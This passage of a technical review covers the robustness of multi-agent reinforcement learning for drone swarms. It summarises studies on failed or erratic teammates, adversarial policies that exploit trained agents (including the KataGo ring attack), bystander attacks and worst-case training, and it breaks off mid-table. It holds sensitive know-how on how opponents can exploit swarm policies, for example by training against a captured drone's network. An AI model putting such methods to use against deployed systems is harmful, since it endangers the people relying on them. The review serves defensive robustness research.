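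Jamming can be worse than random message loss, because a drone may lose contact with distant honest teammates while still hearing a compromised one nearby. Attrition has the same effect if the compromised drones are among the survivors. The argument about resources per link is also weak for a swarm of identical drones, because they all share the same software flaws, and spoofing across an area can make many honest drones report false positions at once.

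A drone can count the messages it receives but not how many of them are false. A designer who wants AME to tolerate two false messages can still calculate how many messages the drone needs. For continuous actions, the minimum is eight when k = 2 and five when k = 1. Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several values of k and switching between them during use. With fewer than five messages, the drone would have to act on its own observations, so its policy must also have learned to work alone.

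## Simulation tests with destroyed, failed and erratic teammates

A drone may also have to work alone because its teammates have crashed. Suppose drone 2, which covers the southern sector in the five-drone search, breaks down. The problem this causes for the other four depends on how drone 2 behaves afterwards.

| Drone 2 | What the others still receive from it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
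| Vanishes | Nothing | Cover the south with four drones |
| Freezes | Nothing, or the same position over and over | Cover the south, and stop counting on a drone that is still on the map |
| Acts at random | True reports of pointless movements | Cover the south without reacting to those movements |
| Acts against the team | Whatever does the most harm | Cover the south and limit the damage |

Researchers use the words fault, crash and malfunction for several of these cases. In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), for example, a "crashed" agent stands still in one task and acts at random in another.

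### Why survivors don't take over

In the simpler of those tasks, two agents on a 10-by-10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. The team loses one point on most steps and earns five for touching a button. Agents trained with QMIX each learned to go straight to the nearest button. When one of them stood still from the start, the other touched its own button and then wandered, although the second button was still worth five points.

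In training, the partner had learned to touch the second button, so the shared reward gave the survivor little reason to learn the way there. The survivor observed only its own location, so it could not see that its partner was standing still. Because the game ends once the agents have touched both buttons, it could have inferred that something was wrong when the game was still running long after the partner should have arrived. But trained teams rarely reach that situation, so the network had little experience of it.

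Inputs that still describe a dead teammate also cause problems. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) used MADDPG, an older actor–critic method, to train three simulated agents to chase a fleeing target. The agents completed 87.2% of chases when nothing failed, but only 38.2% when one of them froze at the fifth step. In the illustrated example, the two survivors got close to the target, then hovered in a corner and let it escape. Their networks still had inputs for the frozen agent, now filled with invalid values. The frozen agent had also relayed messages between the other two, so its failure could cut their link.

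Adding failures to training helps only to a limited extent because useful examples are scarce. The steps before a failure are similar across runs, while the steps after it depend on which agent failed and when. With three agents and 35 steps, there are 105 combinations of failed agent and failure time. An algorithm that samples all recorded steps equally uses much of its training time on situations the agents already handle well.

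### Routine deaths in StarCraft

Units die in most SMAC battles, so training there gives a policy plenty of practice with a shrinking team. But those losses come after the fighting has begun, when the enemy has usually taken damage too and the survivors have moved into position. If a unit is missing from the first step, the team has to start the battle without it against an enemy at full strength. Training may never have included that situation.

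*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 study, notes that ten trained marines beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time. The ten had trained as a team of ten, so the result shows that a team can learn to win when outnumbered by one, but not how a team trained as eleven would do if one marine were missing.

The best-known early result concerns a teammate that stays in play but behaves badly. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took over one of five units in a battle between equal sides, while the other four kept their QMIX policies. Each row of the table covers 500 games.

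| Behaviour of the one unit | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to minimize the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The abstract gives the starting win rate as 98.9%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the findings. Random actions alone account for about 84% of the largest loss of reward, so the team collapsed mainly because one unit stopped doing its job, and deliberate sabotage added little. Being one unit short might be enough to lose an evenly matched battle, but Lin and colleagues did not test four units without the fifth, so the experiment cannot show whether a random teammate is worse than none.

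In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues changed only what the unit observed, assuming an attacker with access to its network. The reward fell to the same level, about 9.4. The unit typically moved away from its team and stayed hidden until the others were nearly beaten.

A bad teammate can also disrupt the behavior of the others. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) tested teams in which one member followed a policy trained to do the most harm. With weaker methods, the remaining units split their fire between two enemies, while units trained with the study's own method, EIR-MAPPO, kept concentrating theirs on one.

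### Practice with smaller teams

When a drone vanishes, the survivors must work as a smaller team. A policy can be prepared for this by training it with smaller teams, even if no drone fails during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) tests this idea most directly, using simulated drones that fly over ground sensors to collect data. The network, a variant of MADDPG, processes teammates as a list of any length and leaves out absent ones, so a dead drone leaves no slot that could contain misleading values.

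De Souza Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of one to eight drones and another on teams of exactly five, both without failures. They tested each policy starting with five drones, where every drone had a fixed probability of failing at each step, except that the last remaining drone never failed. The success rate of the policy trained only on teams of five dropped sharply as failures became more likely. The policy trained on varied team sizes kept a high success rate even when the probability was 1, which removes four of the five drones after the first step.

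A run counts as a success if the drones collect everything within 500 seconds, so the success rate doesn't show most of the delay. In a separate test without failures, teams of five took 46 seconds on average and single drones took 119. Pairs took 149 seconds, longer than a drone alone, which suggests that the policy coordinated two drones badly.

Adding failures to training did not consistently improve results. Policies trained with no failures, a few, or many succeeded in 99.7%, 98.9% and 99.6% of missions when tested at the highest of the three failure rates, 0.2% per drone per step. If a step lasts a second, a drone has about a 6% chance of failing in a typical 31-second mission, so this comparison may have involved few losses. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

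Drone failures are easier to handle in this task because one drone can finish the job alone and the simulator immediately removes a failed drone from every survivor's observations.

Losses can also distort how training assigns credit. A drone destroyed while scouting a dangerous area may have made the team's later success possible, but de Souza Lamenza and colleagues stop counting a drone's rewards when it fails. They saw no sign that this mattered for collecting data, but it could matter more in missions that require drones to take risks.

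### A coach that sets the crash rate

Training with smaller teams does not prepare a policy for a broken teammate that is still moving, so Zhao and colleagues made some units in their StarCraft tests act at random from the start of a battle. A program they call a coach adjusts the crash rate α, the probability that each unit fails. The coach moves α a small fraction of the way towards 1 if the team's results reach a set threshold, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 if they don't. It also discards random selections in which too many units would crash at once.

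These results date from 2022, but they show how an average can mislead. At a crash rate of 10%, no unit crashes in 73% of battles with three units and in 43% of battles with eight. The overall win rate for n units is

W(α) = (1 − α)ⁿ · w₀ + [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] · w₁,

where w₀ is the win rate without a crash and w₁ the win rate with at least one. Zhao and colleagues report W at crash rates of 1% and 10%, which is enough for a rough estimate of both. The estimates assume that w₁ is the same at both rates, and they reproduce the results at 5% to within three points. In the table, the first figure is for plain QMIX and the second for QMIX with the coach.

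| Battle | Reported win rate at 10% | Estimate, no crash | Estimate, at least one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 57% → 79% | 68% → 90% | 26% → 51% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 44% → 52% | 92% → 94% | 7% → 20% |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 72% → 81% | 98% → 96% | 52% → 70% |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 69% → 71% | 92% → 97% | 51% → 52% |

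In the first battle, about 70% of the improvement comes from games in which nothing crashed, so the coach mostly improved the policy in general. In the second, nearly all of the improvement comes from games with a crash, but the team still loses four out of five of those games. In the last, the coach makes almost no difference when a unit crashes. With five seeds and standard deviations of up to 15 points, the smaller differences may be noise.

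Zhao and colleagues suggest why training with random crashes can help even in battles without them. If a simple tactic such as constant attack wins most normal battles, the algorithm gains little from finding a better one. Crashes make the simple tactic fail more often.

### Attention to the right teammates

Shi and colleagues tried to make the network itself handle a failed agent. Their method adds attention, a component that learns how much weight to give each part of the input, to both the actor and the critic. It also samples recorded steps more often if the network still handles them badly. Late in training on a patrol task, the algorithm sampled steps recorded after a failure almost 30% more often than it would have under equal sampling. Without this prioritized sampling, it learned no effective strategy for that task.

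The finished policy completed between 77.0% and 84.6% of tasks, depending on when the agent froze, and 84.1% when nothing failed. With a failure at the fifth step, it completed 78.9%, about twice the earlier 38.2%. The earlier figure came from a policy that had never trained with failures, and the two may come from different versions of the chase. Ordinary MADDPG trained with failures, a fairer comparison, came close to the new method in a navigation task and did worse in the others.

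*Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier use of attention, to handle misleading information. Only one of three agents sees the true positions of the landmarks, and the method has to learn whose observations to use. In the hardest version it scored −42.5, compared with −43.9 for the best earlier method and −41.3 for an ideal choice of what to share. No agents are lost in these tests, so the result is not evidence about lost teammates.

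### MARTA's targeted failures

Random failures waste much of the training on moments when a failure does little harm. MARTA, first released in 2025, instead learns when a failure would hurt most. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, describe it as an addition to existing training methods. At each step of training:

1. Every agent proposes its normal action, and a network called the Adversary proposes a faulty one for each.
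2. A second network, the Switcher, picks one agent to fail, or none.
3. The simulator carries out the faulty action for that agent and the normal actions for the rest.
4. The team learns to raise its reward and the Adversary to lower it. The Switcher also learns to lower it, but pays a cost c for every failure it causes.

Because of the penalty c, the Switcher should cause a failure only when the team's expected loss exceeds c. If c were zero, it could cause failures constantly, and the team might become too cautious. Another version limits the Switcher to a fixed number of failures. In a simulated road network, the Switcher caused failures mostly at junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave. Mguni and colleagues prove that training converges to a unique solution in simplified settings, but the proof does not cover the deep networks in their experiments.

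The abstract lists gains of up to 116.7% in SMAC and 44.6% in level-based foraging, a task where agents must gather around food to collect it. Both percentages match the reported returns, shown here with standard deviations over three seeds. VDN, a simpler method related to QMIX, adds up the agents' values.

| Task and base method | Return without MARTA | Return with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
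| StarCraft, 3 marines, VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, 3 marines, QMIX | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines, VDN | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 | 9.8% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines, QMIX | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |
| Foraging, QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Foraging, VDN | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |

The largest percentage gains start from very low returns. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a team that won nearly every battle scored 20. If MARTA's tests use the same scale, a team that scores 5.57 probably still loses most of its battles. In foraging, VDN without MARTA scored as much as QMIX with it, even though VDN's agents failed at 40% of steps and QMIX's at 20%. Switching from QMIX to VDN would therefore have helped as much as adding MARTA. MARTA raised returns in every task, which is more convincing than the size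 of any one gain.

MARTA also did much better than a version that caused failures at random moments, which supports choosing the moments. In other tests, the failures changed after training. When the same agent failed in training and in use, MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed about equally well. When any agent could fail at any step in use, MARTA did better in all four environments. In the road network, it also kept its performance as failures became more frequent, while plain QMIX got worse quickly. Mguni and colleagues present these comparisons as graphs, one of which shows that MARTA still does worse when the failures don't match those in training.

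In MARTA's tests, a failing agent misbehaves but is not destroyed. At each step, with a set probability, an agent acts randomly or harmfully, and it may act normally at the next step. This resembles an intermittent fault in a motor or controller. A drone that is shot down never returns, so the results are only indirect evidence about attrition.

### Several losses at once, and the loss of a relay

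Most of these experiments disable one agent at a time. Zhao and colleagues' battles sometimes include two or more crashes, but their averages combine these battles with the rest. The clearest test of simultaneous losses removes four of the five drones in the data-collection task, but the survivor can do that task without help. None of the studies removes a group of neighbouring drones, as an explosion or shared software fault might, from a task that the rest can finish only together. Lee and colleagues also disabled units in their experiments on worst-case training, again in StarCraft.

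Which agents fail matters as much as how many. Random selection usually misses the few members that hold a network together. Shi and colleagues are an exception, since they froze the relay in a team of three. In one of their examples, a surviving agent slowed down and waited for its teammate to come back into range, and the two then resumed the chase. The teams here are also far too small to show the sudden fragmentation that percolation theory predicts for large swarms. MARTA's Switcher already searches for the agent that would do the most harm if disabled, so researchers could use it after training to identify a swarm's most critical member.

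### Telling a dead teammate from a jammed one

In many of these tests, the survivors know which teammates have failed. In De Souza Lamenza and colleagues' tests, drones share their status over perfectly reliable links. In Shi and colleagues' tests, agents receive a label marking each teammate as normal, out of communication range, or faulty. A real drone would have to infer that label from a teammate's silence, which jamming also causes.

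Communication studies usually make the opposite simplification, interrupting messages without removing any agents. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) blocks all messages for up to 95% of the steps, and success falls gradually. All four agents survive these tests, so a teammate is never silent because it has been destroyed.

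How long a drone should wait before it gives up on a silent teammate depends on what else could explain the silence. Suppose, as an invented example, that jamming silences drone 2 ten times as often as a crash does, and that jamming ends at random after a minute on average. After t seconds of silence, the probability that drone 2 has crashed is

P = 1 / (1 + 10e^(−t/60)).

| Silence | Probability of a crash |
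|---|---|
| Just begun | 9% |
| 1 minute | 21% |
| 2 minutes | 42% |
| 3 minutes | 67% |

Independent message loss causes only short silences, so a policy trained with it in the simulator would instead learn that a drone silent for five seconds has almost certainly crashed. Under this jamming, a drone silent for that long would still be working about nine times out of ten. The other drones would abandon their own sectors to search one that drone 2 is still covering.

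The right moment to act also depends on how bad each mistake is. If leaving the south unsearched is three times as bad as searching it twice, the other drones should take over once the probability of a crash passes 25%, which in this example happens after about 72 seconds. A policy could learn such a rule, but only if its training includes both crashes and long periods of jamming, and the other drones are not told which has occurred.

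A 2025 study by Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, cited by De Souza Lamenza and colleagues, comes close to this. It tested drones tracing plumes under both permanent losses and communication blackouts. Strong interference at a drone's receiver, or several distant teammates going silent at the same moment, would also suggest jamming. These clues would fail when an opponent jams the swarm while also shooting at it.

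## Tests against opponents trained to exploit a policy

An opponent that cannot jam a swarm or shoot at it may still learn to beat it by studying how it behaves. An adversarial policy is an opponent's behaviour trained to exploit the weaknesses of one policy, called the victim. The opponent makes only moves that the task allows and does not alter the victim's inputs or messages, so message authentication and filters give no protection.

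The victim's network stays fixed while the opponent trains. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the attacker can then treat the victim as part of the environment, with the victim's reactions included in the transition probabilities. This leaves the attacker with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The algorithms that trained the victim can solve it, using a reward for making the victim fail.

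### Why a policy away from equilibrium has a weakness

In an invented example, a drone guards one of two gates each night and an intruder tries one of them. The drone scores 1 if it guards the gate the intruder tries and 0 if not. The intruder in the simulator chooses the north gate on 60% of nights.

| How often the drone guards the north gate | Average score in training | Average score against the best intruder | Exploitability |
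|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% of nights | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| 50% of nights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Training favours the first policy because it has the highest score. An intruder who always goes south beats it every night.

Guarding each gate half the time guarantees an average score of 0.5 against any intruder, and no policy guarantees more. This score is the minimax value of the game. Only an equilibrium policy guarantees it, so every other policy scores less than 0.5 against at least one intruder. Exploitability measures this shortfall. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how far the best possible opponent scores above the minimax value. The same argument holds for any two-sided game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

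The intruder can estimate the drone's probabilities by trying each gate repeatedly. In ten attempts at each gate against the second policy, it would meet the drone about eight times at the north gate and twice at the south gate.

Retraining the drone against the new intruder doesn't solve the problem, because self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The drone would learn to always guard the south, and the intruder would switch back to the north.

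Researchers can't calculate the best opponent in large games, so they train one and measure how well it does. The result is a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was poorly trained. The same doubt applies to Jiang's inconclusive test of self-play in UC-PSRO.

### SUB-PLAY's attacks on pursuit teams

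The main test against a team is a 2024 study by Ma, Dai and colleagues, which uses two games in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. In both, the attacker controls one to four evaders, and the victim is a team of two or three slower pursuers that try to touch them. The second game adds food for the evaders, a forest that hides whoever is in it, and a lead pursuer that sees everything and can communicate with the others.

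The attacker knows how many pursuers there are but has no access to their networks. Its view is also incomplete, because the simulator hides pursuers at random, beyond a certain distance, or in the forest. SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of pursuers an evader might see and switches between them during the game. It shares training examples between similar situations so that the policies for rare situations get enough data.

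On average, the attacks lowered the victim's performance to between 52% and 59% of its normal level, depending on what limited the attacker's view. Training an attacker against MADDPG pursuers took about 46 minutes on average, compared with 32 hours to train the pursuers.

Evaders trained to exploit a team of three MADDPG pursuers did almost as well when they saw none of the pursuers as when they saw all of them. In these games, which had two evaders, the pursuers normally caught an evader in about 90% of runs. This fell to 62.6% against trained evaders that saw every pursuer, and to 63.8% against those that saw none. An evader that sees no pursuers cannot react to them, so it must have learned a way of moving that this team handles badly. Ma, Dai and colleagues observed that the evaders tended to flee to the edge of the map at full speed and stay there.

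A further test suggests that this is not simply a good way to evade anyone. The table gives the share of runs in which the pursuers caught an evader when a quarter of the attacker's observations of them were hidden.

| Pursuers | Against scripted evaders | Against evaders trained to beat the learned team |
|---|---|---|
| Learned team | 90.0% | 57.9% |
| Rule-based team | 26.1% | 30.7% |

The same evaders did worse than scripted ones against a rule-based team, so their advantage was specific to the learned team. Evaders trained by ordinary self-play had no such advantage, and the learned team caught them in 92% of runs.

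The table also shows that an exploitable policy can still be the better choice. Even against an opponent trained to exploit it, the learned team caught evaders nearly twice as often as the rule-based team. But nobody trained an opponent to exploit the rule-based team, so its worst case could be lower than 26%.

Ma, Dai and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Retraining against the attacker.** Five rounds did not stop newly trained attacks from working.
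- **Switching between several policies.** If the attacker had practised against all of them, its effectiveness fell by at most 0.3%. If it had practised against only a third, the reduction averaged about 13% over 30 tests, but ranged from 43% to a slight increase.
- **Continuing to adjust the policy during use.** This helped only a little, probably because the adjusted policy remained similar to the original.

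### Attacks by bystanders

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents instead of direct opponents. These agents share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task. Their reward depends on visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victim or delays to its task. The table shows the victims' success rates.

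| Victim's task | No attack | With adversarial bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1 marine against 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, 1 colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, 10 mixed units against 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The paper's text claims a fall from at least 95% to at most 10% in every case, but the two driving results do not match this. The bystanders' presence alone does not explain the effect, because with an older reward scheme they reduced the win rate in the eight-marine battle by only about 20%, compared with 80% under the new scheme.

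On one StarCraft map, retraining the victim policy raised its win rate under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Another defence, PATROL, kept a single marine's win rate at 82% under attack. This fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues retrained the attackers and changed how many there were.

Testing a policy with adversarial teammates requires a different method, because a teammate can always ruin a shared task by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) searches for teammates that cause failure without this kind of self-sabotage. In a simulated kitchen, one such teammate reduced a fixed policy's reward from 240 to 4.6.

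### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The victims in these studies may have lost simply because they were poor players. Research on the board game Go tests this explanation with a victim far stronger than any human. The results are historical, since they come from AI systems built before 2025, but they are still the clearest evidence that a policy can be strong without being robust.

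Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play. KataGo's network suggests moves, and a search then examines how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions considered per move. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights.

The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. When KataGo was given a hand-written rule about passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

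Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the corrected program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it searched with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

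This attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so a single ranking by strength cannot predict who will win.

Ma, Dai and colleagues report a success rate of over 77% for the Go attack, probably from an earlier version of the paper on the attack. The final version reports 97.3% against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. The table shows the ring attack's results against later versions of the defence. Most of these results are from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), and the 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board* (2024).

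| Go program | Visits per move | Win rate of the best ring attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
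| KataGo May 2024, with examples of newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the defences. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. For instance, the May 2023 network won all 50 test games against the original attacker with only 32 visits per move. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring attack that worked against the network.

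Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training the attacker took 6% of the computation used to train that network.

The nine-round defence shows why old opponents make a poor test. The final program beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. Three intermediate versions also looked more robust than the final one until the last attacker beat them all.

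More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but learned swarm policies normally choose each action in a single pass through the network. They are therefore most comparable to KataGo without search, which lost every game to the ring attack.

Changing the network type ruled out the way KataGo's original type of network processes the board as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

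### How many encounters an attacker needs

Go is well suited to training an opponent to exploit a policy because the rules are exact, the board is fully visible, and the attacker can replay games against the same program without limit. By contrast, an opponent facing a drone swarm has to deal with wind, sensor errors and limited practice.

In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues trained each new pursuer or evader for 50 million steps, at 50 decisions a second. That is about 11.6 days of continuous flight, or at least 100,000 encounters of up to ten seconds each. Thousands of simulated encounters can run in parallel, but no opponent could stage 100,000 in the field.

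If an opponent can run the network from a captured drone, it can practise against that network in simulation. Drones of the same type may all carry the same weights, so one captured drone could expose a whole swarm. Ma, Dai and colleagues add that a manufacturer may leave the same policy in use for months or years between updates. The opponent would still need a simulator realistic enough that tactics learned there also work in flight.

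An attack may rarely succeed if it was trained against a copy that differs from the target policy. The ring attack, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman Go programs.

Repeated encounters can also help an opponent who has no copy of the policy. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying records of the attacker's games, without a computer's help. He then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. This shows that people can copy a known exploit, but they might not find one as quickly, because the records came from an attacker that had already done the long training. A simple habit, like the one the evaders in SUB-PLAY learned without seeing their pursuers, might be easier to discover by chance.

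Some weaknesses found in simulation may not exist outdoors. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026), the evader quickly learned to fly close to the arena walls because the pursuers avoided crossing the boundary. Gavin and Bronz added a penalty that kept the evader near the centre. SUB-PLAY's evaders also went to the edge of the map, so some of the damage they caused may depend on the map having an edge. However, a real swarm confined to a permitted area could have the same weakness at its boundary.

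Both drone studies train policies against a growing collection of past opponents to prevent exploitation, with more practice against the difficult ones. Each reports that this produces more robust policies than training against only the latest opponent. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also flew their policies on two small real drones. But the nine-round Go program had succeeded against a collection of opponents too before a new attacker beat it.

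In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a position paper without experiments, Imani and Lan (2026) argue that opponents with AI will observe a team, probe its responses and adapt to its corrections, so tests with a fixed threat model can no longer establish safety. In the simulation and Go studies, defences that worked against known attackers often failed against new ones, which supports part of this argument. Those studies do not show how quickly an opponent could adapt in the field.

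A more useful test for a swarm would freeze its policy, train new opponents against it, and plot how well it performs as the number of encounters grows. A policy that fails after 50 encounters is a problem even if no drone is captured, while one that fails only after 100,000 is mainly at risk if an opponent obtains a copy.

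## Experiments on worst-case training

Defences against known attackers often fail against new ones, so some researchers let the attacker change while the team is learning. In worst-case training, a simulated attacker searches for the disturbance that hurts the current policy most, and the team learns to perform well despite it.

### The best average and the best worst case

The goal of worst-case training is

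max over π of ( min over δ in D of J(π, δ) ).

Here π is the team's policy, D is the set of disturbances that the designer allows, and J(π, δ) is the team's performance with policy π under disturbance δ. The attacker chooses δ from D to minimize J, and the designer trains π to maximize that minimum.

Suppose the five drones in the search team can either use radio to divide the area among themselves or search overlapping areas without communicating. The table gives invented success rates for these two policies under three disturbances.

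| Policy | Links cut | One drone lost | Cameras degraded | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the area by radio | 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Search overlapping areas | 60% | 54% | 60% | 58% | 54% |

Ordinary training on all three disturbances would favour the first policy, and worst-case training would favour the second. Worst-case training uses only the minimum, so it does not account for how likely each disturbance is. The second policy has the higher average only when links are cut in more than about 52% of missions, assuming the other two disturbances are equally common.

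The choice of D matters just as much. If the designer leaves cut links out of D, the first policy has both the better average and the better worst case, so worst-case training would select it even though it fails under jamming.

### Why training only approximates the minimum

A designer can test every disturbance when there are only three, but real sets are far too large for that. In a StarCraft battle with eight marines on each side, a living marine has up to 13 possible actions. An attacker that controls one marine per step therefore has up to 104 options at each step, which makes about 117 million sequences over four steps. Changes to observations are continuous, so they cannot be listed. The most harmful disturbance also changes with the policy. In the table, cut links are worst for the first policy and a lost drone is worst for the second.

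Researchers therefore use substitutes for the true minimum. A gradient-based attacker, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates whether raising or lowering each number in an observation would make the agent's chosen action look worse, then moves every number slightly in that direction. A learned attacker is a second network rewarded when the team does badly. Either may miss the most harmful disturbance, so the true worst-case win rate may be lower than the one measured under attack, and worst-case training has no guarantee like the one AME gives for single actions. Han and colleagues also proved that if the attacker can falsify observations, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

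The earlier methods for teams are now mainly of historical interest. They differ most in what the attacker may change:

- M3DDPG (2019) changes the actions of the other agents. Each agent learns as if all the others were acting slightly against it, and a single gradient step determines how.
- ERNIE (2023) changes each agent's observations within a small limit. Training penalizes the policy if its action probabilities change much in response.
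- ROMANCE (2023) overrides agents' actions at a limited number of steps. It trains the team against a population of attackers, called EGA, that evolves to be both harmful and varied.

### The Wolfpack attack and WALL

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attackers like these usually disturb one agent at a time, so its teammates learn to come to its aid. Their Wolfpack attack targets the helpers too:

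1. A prediction network estimates how much an attack starting at each moment would lower the team's expected reward. Moments with a larger predicted loss are more likely to be chosen.
2. The attacker picks one unit at random and makes it take the action that the team's value network rates worst for the team.
3. It calculates which teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
4. For the next three steps, it controls those teammates instead.

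The attack happens once or twice per battle. The attacker knows the full game state and has access to the team's value network. Against a real swarm, the attacker would need to control the flight software on several drones.

WALL defends against this attack by training the team under it. RARL trains the team against a single attacker that adapts to the team, and RAP trains it against attackers drawn from a population. The table gives win rates averaged over six StarCraft maps and five random seeds, with QMIX as the base method throughout.

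| Training | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random actions | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL did best in every column, including against the two attacks it had not trained on. More surprisingly, training with random actions (second row) protected the team against Wolfpack better than four methods designed to make policies robust. The ranking depends on the base method, however. When either of two alternatives replaced QMIX, RAP beat random training against Wolfpack by at least three percentage points.

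### How IBAL breaks up a team

A year later, much of the same group published interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL). Its attacker tries to stop one part of the team from influencing the other. Lee and colleagues measure influence with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If drone 2 turns north or south with equal probability and drone 3 always turns the other way, the mutual information between their choices is 1 bit. The mutual information is zero if drone 3 ignores drone 2.

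Before each training battle, the software randomly splits the team into a small group and a large one. It then zeroes the inputs that contain the most information about the other group. The theory concerns only what the small group sees, but the software zeroes inputs for both groups. A marine cut off from seven others loses 35 of its 80 input values.

The attack also sometimes forces units in the small group to take the actions that have the least mutual information with what the large group is doing. In the examples Lee and colleagues illustrate, these units usually retreat. The maximum probability of these forced actions rises by 10% whenever the team's success rate reaches 80%, so the attack gets stronger as the team improves.

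The attacker minimizes influence between the groups rather than the team's reward, so this is not strictly the minimax objective. Lee and colleagues prove that training under a given attacker of this kind is equivalent to ordinary training in an altered environment, so QMIX and other standard algorithms can be used unchanged. The proof does not show that this attack is the most harmful one.

### Nine ways of training compared

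The IBAL study has the broadest comparison. Lee and colleagues trained teams of three to ten units in nine ways on six StarCraft maps, with five seeds each, and tested every policy against five attacks. Each policy started from the same kind of pretrained QMIX policy and trained for another 10 million steps. The table gives win rates averaged over the six maps. ATLA uses a learned attacker that changes observations, and the random attack combines noisy observations with random actions.

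| Training | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | IBAL's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
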